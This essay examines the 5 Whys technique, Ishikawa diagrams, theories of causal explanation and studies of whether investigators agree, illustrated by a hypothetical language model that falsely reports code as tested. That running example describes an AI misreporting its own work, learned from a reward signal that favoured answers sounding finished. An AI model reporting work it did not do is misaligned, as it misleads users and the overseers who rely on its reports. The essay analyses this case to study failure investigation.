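# The 5 Whys and AI failures whose causes lie in several teams

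## How the 5 Whys and the Ishikawa diagram are meant to work

The 5 Whys is a technique for investigating failures. An investigator asks why a problem happened, then asks "why?" of each answer, about five times in all, until reaching a cause worth fixing. Toyota made the technique famous in its factories, and hospitals and software companies have since adopted it. It is less clear what the technique can do when an AI model fails. Suppose a company releases a new version of its language model, and within days users notice that it reports computer code as tested when it has run no tests. The training team says the evaluation team should have caught this. The evaluators say they ran every test on their list and nobody told them the training had changed. The product team gave the model too little time to run tests, but had a passing report when it did so. All of this is true, so it is unclear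 whether repeated "why?" questions can still lead to one root cause or whether the result depends on which team the investigator looks at first.

### Ohno's stopped machine

Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota manager who developed the company's production system, explained the technique in *Toyota Production System: Beyond Large-Scale Production*, published in English in 1988. His example, which Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* reproduces from page 17 of the book, starts with a machine that has stopped. Why did it stop? There was an overload, and the fuse blew. Fuses are designed to blow under overload, so a new one would blow too. Why was there an overload? The bearing had too little lubrication, and a dry bearing makes the motor work harder. Oiling it by hand would get the machine running again, but only for a while. Why was the bearing short of oil? The lubrication pump was not pumping enough.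 Why not? The pump's shaft was worn and rattling. A new pump would work well until its shaft wore out too. Why had the shaft worn? The pump had no strainer, and metal scrap got in.

Ohno acts on the strainer because it is the first repair in the series that protects everything above it. A new fuse, fresh oil or a new pump would each restart the machine but leave in place the cause of the next stoppage. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Clarifying the '5 Whys' Problem-Solving Method*, John Shook, an adviser at the institute, explains that Ohno ran a machine shop where the machines often broke down and the staff would patch them at the first level of cause. Shook also suggests checking the result by reading the chain back up with "therefore". There was no strainer, therefore metal chips entered the pump, therefore the shaft wore, therefore too little oil reached the bearing, and so on up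 to the stopped machine. This check can expose a link that doesn't follow, but a chain can pass it and still leave out a second cause that contributed to the failure.

Ohno wanted people to answer each "why?" by looking at the machine. *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* (Paradies, 2007) reproduces a text from a Toyota web page that has since disappeared. In it, Minoura, who worked under Ohno, complains that trainees would deduce five causes instead, and says that on-the-spot observation is the only correct way to answer a "why?". This is a reasonable demand in a machine shop, where someone can open the pump and see the shaft.

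The number five matters much less. In Lean Blog's *Even Ohno's Classic "5 Whys" Example Deserves Another Why* (2026), Mark Graban, a consultant on Toyota's methods, counts seven steps, because Ohno's first and last answers each combine two. Graban also cites Art Smalley, a former Toyota employee, who said that five was simply how many questions this case took at the Kamigo plant. The mechanical details also vary between retellings. In TapRooT's *5-Whys Example*, the machine is a robot and metal shavings clog the pump's intake, while in Ohno's version scrap wears down the pump's shaft. Both versions end at the same missing part, called a strainer in one and a filter in the other.

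Ohno also had a formula, "Five whys equal one how", or 5W=1H. Card (2016) quotes it from page 123 of the book in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, an article on patient safety. The "how" is the remedy. Ohno wrote that repeating the question makes clear "the nature of the problem as well as its solution". Read literally, the formula means that one line of questioning leads to one remedy. The notation looks like a play on 5W1H, the checklist of who, what, when, where, why and how. Toyota's supervisors learned that checklist from Training Within Industry, an American training programme that reached Japan after the war. Isao Kato, who wrote training material under Ohno, told Smalley (2006), in *Summary Notes from Art Smalley Interview with Mr. Isao Kato*, that Ohno at first thought the checklist was all right but later found it too superficial. Miller, in *The Kipling Method vs. the Ohno Method*,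 retells a story from Toyota veterans in which Ohno dismisses the list and tells them to just keep asking "why?" until they find the cause.

### Where the questions came from

Who first thought of asking "why" five times is uncertain. Sakichi Toyoda, the inventor whose loom business grew into the Toyota group, is usually credited, though some writers credit Ohno. TWI Institute's *The Secrets of Isao Kato* (2020) rejects both and credits Kato, who told visitors from the institute that he had proposed the five whys when he went to Ohno's office to answer a complaint. The claim relies on Kato's memory of events more than half a century old, and it appears in a white paper that advertises a course built on his own material. Kato did not mention the five whys in the 2006 interview, even when the discussion turned to Ohno's dissatisfaction with 5W1H. His account may be true, but it needs better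 evidence.

Card traces the 5 Whys to the Toyota Production System and quotes Ohno on using the technique "whenever we find a problem". Another account holds that Toyota devised the questions to work out why a product needed new features, and that people later misapplied them to root causes. It credits Card with this criticism, but Card's article doesn't make that claim and objects to the technique on other grounds.

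Toyota's own statements also conflict with the account. Toyota's *Quality* gives the purpose as finding the root cause when something goes wrong, so that staff can fix the problem and prevent it. Minoura remembered Ohno ordering the five questions for the same reason. The account may be partly true, though. Miller, in *The Toyota Production System by Taiichi Ohno, Chapter 2 Pt.1*, reports that Ohno opens the chapter with the broken machine and then moves on to questions of the form "Why can't we..?", such as why one operator could not run several machines or why goods could not arrive just in time. Ohno thought the whole production system had grown out of such questions. Within the same few pages, then, he used "why?" both to invent new methods and to investigate breakdowns, and nothing there suggests that the breakdowns were an afterthought.

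### Breadth from the diagram, depth from the questions

A series of "why?" questions follows one chain of causes in depth, so investigators often use an Ishikawa diagram to consider a wider range of causes. The diagram sorts the possible causes of one problem into branches. Kaoru Ishikawa, a pioneer of quality control in the Kawasaki shipyards, popularised it in the 1960s. It is also called the fishbone diagram because of its shape. The problem sits at the right as the head, a spine runs off to the left, and each rib stands for a category of cause. In a factory, the categories are usually people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Smaller bones along each rib show the particular causes.

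Ohno did not draw an Ishikawa diagram for the stopped machine, but a group could have. The worn shaft would go under "machine" and the metal scrap under "environment". The group might also suggest that the oil was the wrong grade (material), that no one had the job of inspecting the pump (method), that the machine had no oil pressure gauge (measurement), or that the operator had never learned what a rattling shaft sounds like (people). A group can produce all this in ten minutes, but every entry is only a possible cause until someone checks it.

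When the two tools are used together, the Ishikawa diagram comes first. The group fills in the ribs, checks the entries against the facts and strikes out the ones that fail, such as "wrong grade of oil" when the oil was the right grade. It then asks "why?" repeatedly about an entry that remains. The questions lead from the worn shaft to the missing strainer. From the missing gauge, they might lead to a purchasing decision made years earlier. The group now has two end points where Ohno had one, and the diagram has no rule for choosing between them. It also doesn't show whether two entries on different ribs each did harm alone or only in combination. The diagram is still the broader tool, and Card, who wants hospitals to stop using the 5 Whys to investigate accidents, lists it among the replacements. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) keeps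 the 5 Whys, but only for simple problems.

A *root cause* is the cause at which investigators stop and which they propose to fix. Many people use the phrase to mean the one true origin of a failure, but a failure spread over several teams may not have one. A *contributing factor* is anything that helped cause the failure, whether or not it was the main cause. A *causal chain* gives one cause for each effect, as Ohno's does. A *causal tree* gives every cause that the investigators found for each effect, so it branches. Card draws one for a hospital that gave a drug to the wrong patient. On one branch, staff had not checked the patient's wristband, which was missing. On another, the hospital had put patients with similar names in the same room. A *post-mortem* is a written account of what failed, why, and what the organisation will change. Software companies have long published them after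 outages, and AI companies now do so when a model misbehaves.

### How a language model passes from team to team

A language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the training team sets. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights after its errors. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The team shows it example answers and then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which each answer the model produces receives a score, called the *reward signal*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human raters, from a second model trained to imitate them, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The score is only a proxy for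 what the team wants, so if raters prefer answers that sound finished, the model learns to sound finished. The training team then hands on a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, ideally with notes on what has changed in the data and rewards since the last one.

The evaluation team tests how the checkpoint behaves without changing its weights. It runs sets of questions with known answers, compares the new version with the old, and has people or other models try to provoke harmful output. Some of these results are used in a *release gate*, a test or approval that a model must pass before it reaches users. The evaluators send a report to someone with the authority to release the model, who decides whether to do so. A gate covers only what somebody thought to measure, and good notes from the training team make the evaluators more likely to think of the right things.

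The deployment team turns the checkpoint into a service. It writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), connects tools such as web search, adds filters, sets limits on time and length, and chooses the software and hardware that run the model. Any of these can change how the model behaves without changing its weights, so users may get a model that behaves differently from the one the evaluators tested. The team often releases in stages, watches for complaints, and can return to the earlier version. It may also pass users' ratings and conversations to the training team, which can use them to build the next reward signal. An investigator who traces a complaint about the product to the reward signal may therefore find that the next "why" leads back to the deployment team.

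### What the factory example makes easy

An effect can have several causes that matter, which is easy to miss because Ohno gives each question one answer. His last answer involves two causes, the missing strainer and the metal scrap that got into the pump, and the damage required both. Ohno picks the strainer, presumably because a machine shop will always make scrap and a strainer is cheap. That is a sensible choice of where to act, but it does not follow from the physics of the pump. In the language model example, the first question already has three answers. Users got code that the model wrongly reported as tested because the reward signal gave higher scores to answers that sounded finished, the time limit cut the tests short, and no release gate checked for false reports. Each answer belongs to a different team and could begin its own chain of questions.

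The example also makes it easy to assume that one organisation controls the whole chain of causes. Ohno managed the shop and could have a strainer fitted. Toyota says that anyone who notices a fault can raise an alert and potentially stop production, so that no defect passes to the next process. In the longer robot version that Graban gives on Lean Blog, a team member had taken the filter to fix another robot because the stockroom had none, and the stockroom had none because the reorder level was too low. These causes are all still inside one company, and a manager a level or two up could change any of them. Graban also recounts a conversation in which Jeffrey Liker says that a chain has gone too far when it reaches a supplier's changed specification, because the investigator doesn't control that cause. For AI products, the chain often leads to causes in other companies. A company may license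 its model from one firm, hire another to test it, and write only the system prompt itself. Its investigators can ask why the reward signal favoured answers that sounded finished, but the people who know work for someone else and may have no obligation to reply.

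## Why repeated "why" questions have no natural end

Suppose every supplier did reply, and every engineer remembered everything. The investigators could still go on asking, because they could ask "why?" of each new answer too. This suggests an argument that a series of "why?" questions cannot supply its own end:

1. Every event that an investigator cites as a cause has causes of its own.
2. Nothing in the question "why?" marks any of these causes as the last.
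3. So if the questioning ends, something other than the chain of causes has ended it.

The argument holds up well for the failures that companies investigate, but it proves less than it might seem to.

### Testing the premises

Physics offers possible exceptions to the claim that every cause has causes of its own. In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) points out that particles that once interacted remain correlated after they separate, and that quantum theory gives no causal mechanism for this. Investigators in a machine shop don't encounter such exceptions. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the random draw that usually picks the next word or part of a word. An investigator who reaches the draw can still ask why the model's weights made a false sentence so probable.

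"Why" questions can also continue past a human decision, though this case is harder. A manager who approved a release had reasons, such as a deadline and a passing report, and an investigator wants to know them. Even a firm believer in free will can grant this, although the chain of causes would end at a free decision if such a decision has no prior cause. The events in a post-mortem therefore always have an earlier cause or reason.

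Two proposed rules for choosing the last answer do not by themselves determine where to stop. The first, the *but-for test*, picks the cause without which the failure would not have happened, but too many links pass it. Ohno's machine would have kept running without the worn shaft, without the missing strainer, or without whatever led someone to leave the strainer out. The second rule picks the answer whose repair lasts. But a repair that lasts for this pump may do nothing for the next pump the shop buys, so someone has to decide which machines the repair should protect, and for how long.

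An endless series of "why" questions doesn't discredit the answers along the way. Peter Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, calls the series the "why regress" and argues that it is benign. The same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon takes as long to turn on its axis as it takes to orbit the earth. One can reasonably ask why the two periods match, but a person who can't answer that has still learned something about the moon. In the same way, the missing strainer explains the worn shaft even if nobody finds out why the strainer was missing. The regress is a problem only for someone who thinks the last answer has a special status.

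### Past the strainer

Graban called for another "why?" in the title of the Lean Blog article on Ohno's example. Ohno gives no further answers, but ordinary ones are easy to imagine. Why did the pump have no strainer? The designer copied the drawing of an older pump, which ran in a cleaner part of the plant. Why did the design review miss this? The reviewers' checklist covered pressure and flow but not scrap. Why did it leave out scrap? Nobody had told the reviewers that scrap was ruining pumps. Why not? The mechanics had replaced each worn pump and gone back to work, the habit Ohno wanted to cure.

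Each of these answers suggests a repair. The plant could correct the drawing, add a line to the checklist, or have mechanics report worn parts. Repairs to earlier causes would protect more machines, but they would take longer and have a less certain effect on any one pump. Ohno's purpose was to keep this machine running, and he stopped at the strainer because it was enough for that.

Questioning can also end because the evidence runs out, as when the designer has retired and kept no notes, or the company has deleted the logs. Newton had the same problem with gravity, which he used to explain the tides and the motions of the planets. Van Fraassen quotes him admitting that he had not been able to discover its cause, and declining to guess. Or the answer may depend on something that nobody present is allowed to examine. If an outside firm drew the pump, Ohno's mechanics can ask about the drawing,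 but they have no right to go through the firm's files.

A post-mortem that calls the final entry the "root cause" in all of these cases leaves out why the investigation stopped, which readers need to know. If the evidence ran out, the next cause is unknown, but a better log might reveal it next time. If the investigators had met their purpose, they may know the next cause and have decided not to pursue it. If they lacked access, someone else probably knows the next cause already. For example, a company that traces false test reports to a licensed model and writes "root cause: model behaviour" has stopped because it may not examine the model any further. The firm that trained the model could continue the investigation immediately.

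### "Why this rather than that?"

One way to limit the questions is to make them more specific. Van Fraassen shows that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be several questions. It can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "He was hungry" could explain why he didn't hand it back, but not why he chose the apple over other fruit. On van Fraassen's account, someone who asks "why?" is always asking why one thing happened in contrast to a set of alternatives, which he calls the *contrast-class*. Speakers rarely state the alternatives, because the context usually makes them obvious.

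Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, turns this into a rule for answers. The fact is what happened, and the foil is what happened elsewhere or might have happened instead. A good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. For example, syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a paralysis that late syphilis can cause, only if Jones did not have syphilis. Lipton notes that the rule resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one.

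Suppose the machine next to Ohno's was exposed to the same scrap but kept running because its pump had a strainer. The missing strainer then explains why Ohno's machine stopped rather than its neighbour, while the scrap doesn't, since both machines had it. If we ask instead why the machine stopped this month rather than last month, the answer is that the shaft had finally worn too far, since the strainer was missing in both months. A contrast can therefore separate the strainer from the scrap, which the physics of the pump could not do, without considering what a strainer costs.

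Contrasts also help when the cause is something missing, because many missing things could have prevented the same failure. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) gives the example of milk that went sour because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have been fine if the Queen had put it back, yet nobody would accept her inaction as the explanation. Ohno's pump likewise had no strainer, no magnet, and no apprentice to pick the scrap out by hand, and any of them might have saved the shaft. Comparing the pump with the neighbouring machine singles out the strainer, because that machine had a strainer but no apprentice.

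The teams that disagree about why the language model reports tests it never ran can each be right, because the cause depends on what the failure is compared with. One question is why the new version makes these false reports when the old version did not. A change in the reward signal could explain that, but the release gate's missing check can't if both versions passed through the same gate. Another question is why users of this product get false reports when customers using the same model through another product don't. The time limit is a good candidate there, since the reward signal is common to both products. A third question is why the false reports reached the public instead of turning up in evaluation, and the answer to that is the missing check.

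Someone still has to choose the contrast, and the three questions about the language model are all reasonable. The chosen contrast may not lead to a single cause. Lipton admits that in real life there will "seldom if ever" be only one causal difference between fact and foil. Two successive versions of a model may differ in their training data, reward signal, system prompt and the software that runs them, so the contrast yields several possible causes. Investigators can also restart the regress from whichever difference they choose, for example by asking why the training team changed the reward signal.

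Van Fraassen describes another obstacle, using Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a death in a road accident. The doctor gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, the barrister as the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and the town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and imagines the road without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and imagines better brakes. Their reasoning can't be combined, because each holds fixed what the other varies. A causal tree could list all four answers without contradiction, but naming one of them as *the* cause means deciding what to hold fixed, and people in different jobs will decide differently.

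Although the answer to a "why" question depends so much on who is asking, not every answer will do. Van Fraassen lets context choose only among factors that science counts as relevant, which rules out the colour of Ohno's machine whoever is asking. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that he could avoid an "anything goes" theory of explanation only by adding constraints that his wider philosophy of science did not allow. An investigator needn't share that philosophy, and so can accept the constraints.

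### Deliberate acts and abnormal conditions

Many philosophers deny that some causes deserve to come last. David Lewis dismissed the habit of picking out one cause as "invidious discrimination". In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee call the view behind this egalitarian, meaning that everything an effect depends on is equally its cause. On this view, the flow of electricity to a laptop caused an email to go out just as much as the author did by pressing "send". If that is right, no cause in a chain is a better place to stop than any other.

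Courts can't work like that, since they have to decide who or what caused a harm. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to state the principles that judges and everyone else already use. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) sets out their account and then criticises it. Hart and Honoré divide the factors that pass the but-for test into causes and "mere conditions". A cause has to be either a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition, meaning one that departs from how something usually is or works. When an arsonist burns down a house, the arsonist's act is a cause and the oxygen in the air is a mere condition. But in a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, oxygen could be the cause of a fire.

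A later act can also displace an earlier one as the cause. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, and the flames are about to die out when B, who has nothing to do with A, deliberately pours petrol on them. The forest burns down. For Hart and Honoré, B, not A, caused the fire. Someone tracing its causes backwards would have a principled reason to stop at B.

This is of limited help with AI failures. Hardly anyone involved resembles B, because nobody wanted the model to lie about its tests. They made ordinary decisions, some of them mistaken. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) treats a human error as the starting point of an investigation, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent the next failure rather than to hold someone liable for the last one. Looking for abnormal conditions can also miss the best thing to fix. If none of the pumps in Ohno's shop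 had a strainer, the lack of one was normal there, so the rule would pass over it.

Lipton objects along similar lines that many causes are normal, such as the sun when it warms a rock. He proposes instead that a cause must make the effect significantly more likely and must mark a difference between the effect and its contrast. The likelihood requirement excludes some factors that pass the but-for test. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at a junction. Without the earlier speeding, the car would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry. But the speeding made a collision there no more likely, so Lipton doesn't count it as a cause. The date of a model's release is often like this. Releasing the model a week later would have spared the users who complained, but other users would have complained instead.

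Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, give a better reason for attending to what is abnormal. They report an experiment about a university receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors, who are not, take them too despite her repeated reminders. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to take down an important message. She would have had one if either of them had left a pen behind. People who read the statement that the professor caused the problem rated their agreement at 5.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who read that the assistant caused it averaged 2.8.

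Hitchcock and Knobe propose that when something abnormal happens, people imagine the normal thing happening in its place. If the outcome changes, they call the abnormal event a cause. "Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what the rules require. In the pen story, the rule must be what mainly matters, because both groups usually take pens. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs people to what they ought to change. The department could protect its supply by stopping the assistant from taking pens, but it would be more sensible to make the professor obey the rule.

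Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews later experiments in which the pattern reverses. When either of two causes would have been enough by itself, people tend to pick the more normal one. Woodward concludes that people select causes in regular ways that often serve a purpose, although they sometimes single out a cause when their purpose gives them no reason to.

### When teams have different norms

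The receptionist's rule was clear, and everybody in the story knew it. The teams behind the language model have no such rule, and each has its own idea of who should have prevented the false reports. If each team imagines events going as they should have gone, as Hitchcock and Knobe describe, each will change something different and arrive at a different cause. The teams may agree on every fact about what led to what. Investigating the causal chain further won't settle their disagreement, which is about what each team owed the others.

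The problem is worse when the causes are omissions, as several are in this example. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, appeal to norms to explain why people pick out one omission from countless others. Lavelle and colleagues are warier, and describe explanations that rest on people's responsibilities as "a sort of blame-game". They would let the question being asked decide which omission to pick out, and that question need not be about who was responsible.

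Hart and Honoré observed that the cause people name depends on who is asking. In their example, an Indian peasant blames a famine on the drought, while the World Food Authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves. Lipton reads these as answers to two different questions, so they don't conflict. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it came to India and not to countries that had them. Separating the questions would also ease some arguments between AI teams, but it would not show the company which team has to change its work.

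If the company's written release rules require the training team to report every change to the reward signal, the evaluators have a strong case. But if everyone routinely ignores that rule, the two senses of "normal" conflict, because failing to report a change is usual but still breaks the rule. Hitchcock and Knobe say that people combine the two senses into one overall judgement, but they don't say what that judgement will be. And if the training team and the evaluators work for different companies, they may have no shared procedure.

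### How investigators stop in practice

In practice, investigators do stop. Jens Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argues that finding the causes of an accident after the fact depends on a pragmatic *stopping rule*, which determines when investigators stop looking for further causes. He describes them as working backwards until they reach an abnormal event that is familiar enough to serve as an explanation and for which they know a cure. This is close to Hart and Honoré's account of abnormality, but adds the requirement of a known remedy. Whether investigators should stop there is a separate question.

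The rule depends on the investigators' experience as much as on the accident. A mechanic who knows only fuses will stop at the fuse. A company with a large evaluation team has people who know how to write another test, so its investigators will be inclined to stop at a missing test. They will be less inclined to stop at a reward signal that favours confident answers if nobody at the company knows how to correct it. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* likewise lists subjectivity in selecting events and the conditions that link them among the problems with explaining accidents as chains of events.

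The psychologist James Reason did much to make investigators look further back for causes. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) argued that several recent disasters had begun with mistakes and violations made long before anyone could see an emergency coming, and that many factors then combined, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Reason is best known for the Swiss cheese model, in which an organisation's defences are slices with holes in them and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) describes the model as among the most popular in the field, but also widely criticised. An investigator who applied Reason's early argument without restraint would go from the pump to the purchasing budget, and from there to the national economy.

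Reason himself later warned that the search for distant causes may have gone too far. He objected that remote conditions, such as the general culture of an industry, are largely outside the control of the people who run the system, and that many organisations live with the same conditions and have no accident. Lipton makes a similar point with a joke about students who explain a late essay by beginning, "Well, you know about the Big Bang…" This doesn't explain the lateness, because the Big Bang also lies behind the essays handed in on time.

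Pressure to release a model before a rival does is probably the most tempting remote cause to name in an AI post-mortem. It may well have contributed, but it doesn't alone explain why this release went wrong, because the same company felt the same pressure before its previous release and reported those test results honestly. A regulator who asks why AI companies release faulty products more often than aircraft makers do is explaining a different comparison, and might be right to stop at competitive pressure.

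## Whether different investigators reach the same root cause

If investigators stop at causes they know how to fix, as Rasmussen argued, then people with different experience should stop at different causes. A technique is *determinate* if competent teams who apply it to the same evidence reach the same cause. To test whether the 5 Whys is determinate for the language model that reports tests it never ran, the company could give several teams the same training notes, evaluation report and product logs, keep the teams from talking to each other, and compare the root causes they reach.

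To compare the root causes that different teams reach, someone would have to decide which answers count as the same, since "no test for false reports" and "evaluation checklist out of date" may describe one cause or two. Some answers would match by chance. Agreement wouldn't prove the teams right, because people who took the same course may overlook the same things. But if competent teams reached different causes, the evidence and the 5 Whys together would not have been enough to determine the answer, and a company that had asked only one team would not have learned this.

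### One medication error, three chains

Alan Card's article on patient safety argues that the 5 Whys would fail such a test. The World Health Organization and the English National Health Service both promote the technique. Card attributes its popularity to its simplicity, its Toyota pedigree and its usefulness in teaching, and finds no evidence that it is effective. Card's main example is the hospital that gave a drug to the wrong patient, for which the article offers three chains of answers:

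| | Chain ending at the printer's design | Chain ending at purchasing | Chain ending at ward culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody checked the wristband | The wristband was missing | Patients with similar names shared a room |
| 2 | The wristband was missing | The ward's wristband printer was broken | Staff could not juggle the beds |
| 3 | The ward's wristband printer was broken | The hospital had bought an unreliable printer | Too few nurses for an influx of patients |
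| 4 | A label had jammed | It had a poor process for buying "non-clinical" equipment | Norovirus had affected the nurses |
| 5 | The product was badly designed | Nobody saw such equipment as critical to safety | Staff neglected slow infection-control routines |
| 6 | | | A culture of "just get the job done" |

Two of the chains include the same broken printer but end at different causes. One includes a question about the label jam and ends with the manufacturer. The other omits that question, which leaves room for questions about the hospital's own purchasing. It also omits the question of why nobody checked the wristband, so a team following it would not discover that staff had been reluctant to wake the patient, or that the system let them give a drug without any check. The technique has no rule for how large a step each answer should take. Setting the number of answers at five doesn't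 solve this, since the chain about ward culture has six answers and would end at infection control if the team stopped at five.

Card's causal tree for the same error has 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. A single root cause is little more than 1% of the possible targets for repair, and two would be under 3%. These percentages count every cause equally, although some would be nearly impossible to fix and fixing others would make little difference. They measure how much a single chain leaves unexamined, not how much safety the hospital loses.

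Card also disputes the assumption that the last cause in the chain is the best one to fix. If the hospital could install one perfect safeguard, the best place would be close to the accident, because once nobody can give a drug without checking the wristband, neither a broken printer nor an outbreak of norovirus can lead to this error. Real safeguards are imperfect, but Card still thinks a bar-code reader that enforces the check is more likely to prevent another such error than a better printer. Distant causes can be good targets too, so a cause's position in the chain is a poor guide to whether it is worth fixing. A change of culture would be difficult but would affect almost every safety problem in the hospital, and explaining to patients why staff keep asking their names would be quick and cheap.

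One author wrote all three chains, adapting the case from an earlier article to make a point. The chains show that several explanations can be equally reasonable, but not how often real teams would produce different ones. Card thinks it "unlikely that any two teams would independently arrive at exactly the same results", but the article reports no test of this prediction. In a real hospital, every team might settle on the printer because they can see a label stuck in it.

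### The lights at the Lincoln Memorial

Card finds similar gaps in the best-known teaching example of the 5 Whys. In the usual version, the Washington Monument is deteriorating because staff use harsh chemicals to clean off pigeon droppings. The pigeons come to eat spiders, the spiders come to eat midges, and the midges come because the monument is the first to light up at night. The solution is to turn on the lights an hour later.

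Card's corrections draw on *5 Whys Folklore* (Gross, 2014), which traced the story to Donald Messersmith, an entomologist at the University of Maryland. The building was the Lincoln Memorial, and Gross adds the Jefferson Memorial. The cleaning did harm mainly through the water, not the chemicals. Pigeons were not involved, though according to Gross starlings and sparrows left some of the mess. Most of the washing was needed because midges, dazzled by the lights, splattered themselves and their eggs on the walls. Washing was only one source of damage, so an investigator could just as well have answered the first "why?" with acid rain, rising damp or frost, and someone planning future monuments might have asked why the builders chose marble.

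The lighting change did reduce the number of midges. For six weeks in 1990, the National Park Service turned the lights on an hour after sunset three nights a week. Messersmith and a team of students counted about 85% fewer midges on those nights. An early retelling, the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Unfortunately Ecological Abe*, gives the reduction as 90% and ends there, suggesting that the government give an award to whoever was responsible. But tourists who came to photograph the memorials at sunset complained, and the Park Service went back to the old hours. It then tried wires, spikes, netting and clear plastic, but according to Gross these did little to reduce the cleaning.

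Card attributes the remedy's failure to an incomplete understanding of what the memorial was for. One more "why?" might have helped, since asking why the lights came on at sunset would probably have led to the visitors. Gross describes all these complications but still calls the timing of the lights the "underlying root cause", while Card treats the whole chain as incomplete. They rely on much the same documents. The most likely reason they differ is that Gross wants to explain why the memorials needed so much washing, and Card wants to explain why the stone was decaying.

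### What happened when several analysts studied the same event

Researchers have run experiments that come close to testing whether different investigators reach the same root cause, though with more elaborate methods than a single chain of "why?" questions. Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, used PRISMA, which is in effect the 5 Whys with branches and a written stopping rule. *Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards*, a later hospital study, describes the procedure. The analyst puts the incident at the top of a tree, writes every direct cause beneath it, and keeps asking "why?" under each one until the objective information runs out or the cause lies outside the hospital.

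Smits and colleagues sampled 300 reports from 30 hospital units. Experienced analysts had already examined these reports, and the researchers arranged a second analysis of each. In half the sample they compared the root causes themselves. The descriptions agreed in 54% of cases, agreed partly in 17% and did not agree in 29%. For the number of root causes per event, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

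κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when analysts agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.46. The other 150 reports were used to test how consistently analysts sorted root causes into categories, such as technical, organisational and human. Kappa was higher for this task, at 0.71 for the broadest categories and 0.63 for the narrowest.

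Smits and colleagues conclude that the method is reliable, while the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in its summary of the study, calls the agreement "only moderate". Which description is fairer depends on how a hospital uses the method. A hospital that pools hundreds of reports to find recurring kinds of cause mainly needs agreement on categories, but one that investigates a single accident and acts on the result has more reason to worry about the 29%, especially because both analysts worked from the same written report and neither had to gather evidence.

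Most disagreements about categories concerned external causes, and Smits and colleagues suggest merging these into one category. Merging them would raise the agreement score, but a company that got its model from one firm and its tests from another would then know only that the cause lay outside the company.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a more recent experiment, in which 30 safety specialists analysed a fatal crash with three methods, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. In the crash, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The researchers gave the specialists a list of causes, so they didn't have to discover any. With AcciMap, for example, they placed 37 factors on eight levels of the system and drew links to show which factors had influenced which.

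The researchers compared ten of the specialists with one another. With AcciMap, a typical pair matched on 57% of the placements but only 27% of the links. On average, only 36% of the links that a person drew in the second session had also appeared in that person's first. Of the three methods, analysts agreed most when using STAMP-CAST, which classifies failures of control and feedback, but their overall agreement was still only 57%. No method reached the 80% that the researchers had set as acceptable.

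These figures could be too low for skilled investigators, since most participants were new to the methods and had an hour for each analysis. They could also be too high for real investigations, because participants were given a finished list of causes and real investigators are not. Different questions and professional norms can lead two people to different causes, but they don't easily explain why one person with the same job and instructions draws different links a month later, so some of the disagreement between investigators must be ordinary inconsistency.

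*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also summarises two smaller studies. Goncalves Filho and colleagues compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causes identified overlapped by 65% between analyses that used STAMP-CAST and by 38% between those that used AcciMap, but by as little as 8% between analyses that used different methods. Igene and colleagues had three teams apply AcciMap to a healthcare case. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links, and they agreed more about the people and processes directly involved than about the organisation above them. If that pattern holds for AI failures, teams will more readily agree that the model made false reports than agree on why the company released it.

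Investigators may still disagree even if they are experts in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* describes a trial in military air traffic control where human factors specialists and air traffic controllers received the same training, then classified the findings of 14 incident reports. Consensus was similarly low in both groups.

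None of these experiments tested the 5 Whys as a single chain, so they don't give a rate of agreement for it, but the rate could be low. Suppose two teams whose answers have matched so far have an 80% chance of matching on the next one. They would match on all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), or 59% if the chance at each step were 90%. The true rate of agreement on the root cause might be higher, because teams can differ at some steps and still reach the same cause, especially if it is obvious. A causal tree has less of this problem because it can keep both answers when two people disagree.

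### Methods and pressures that shape the answer

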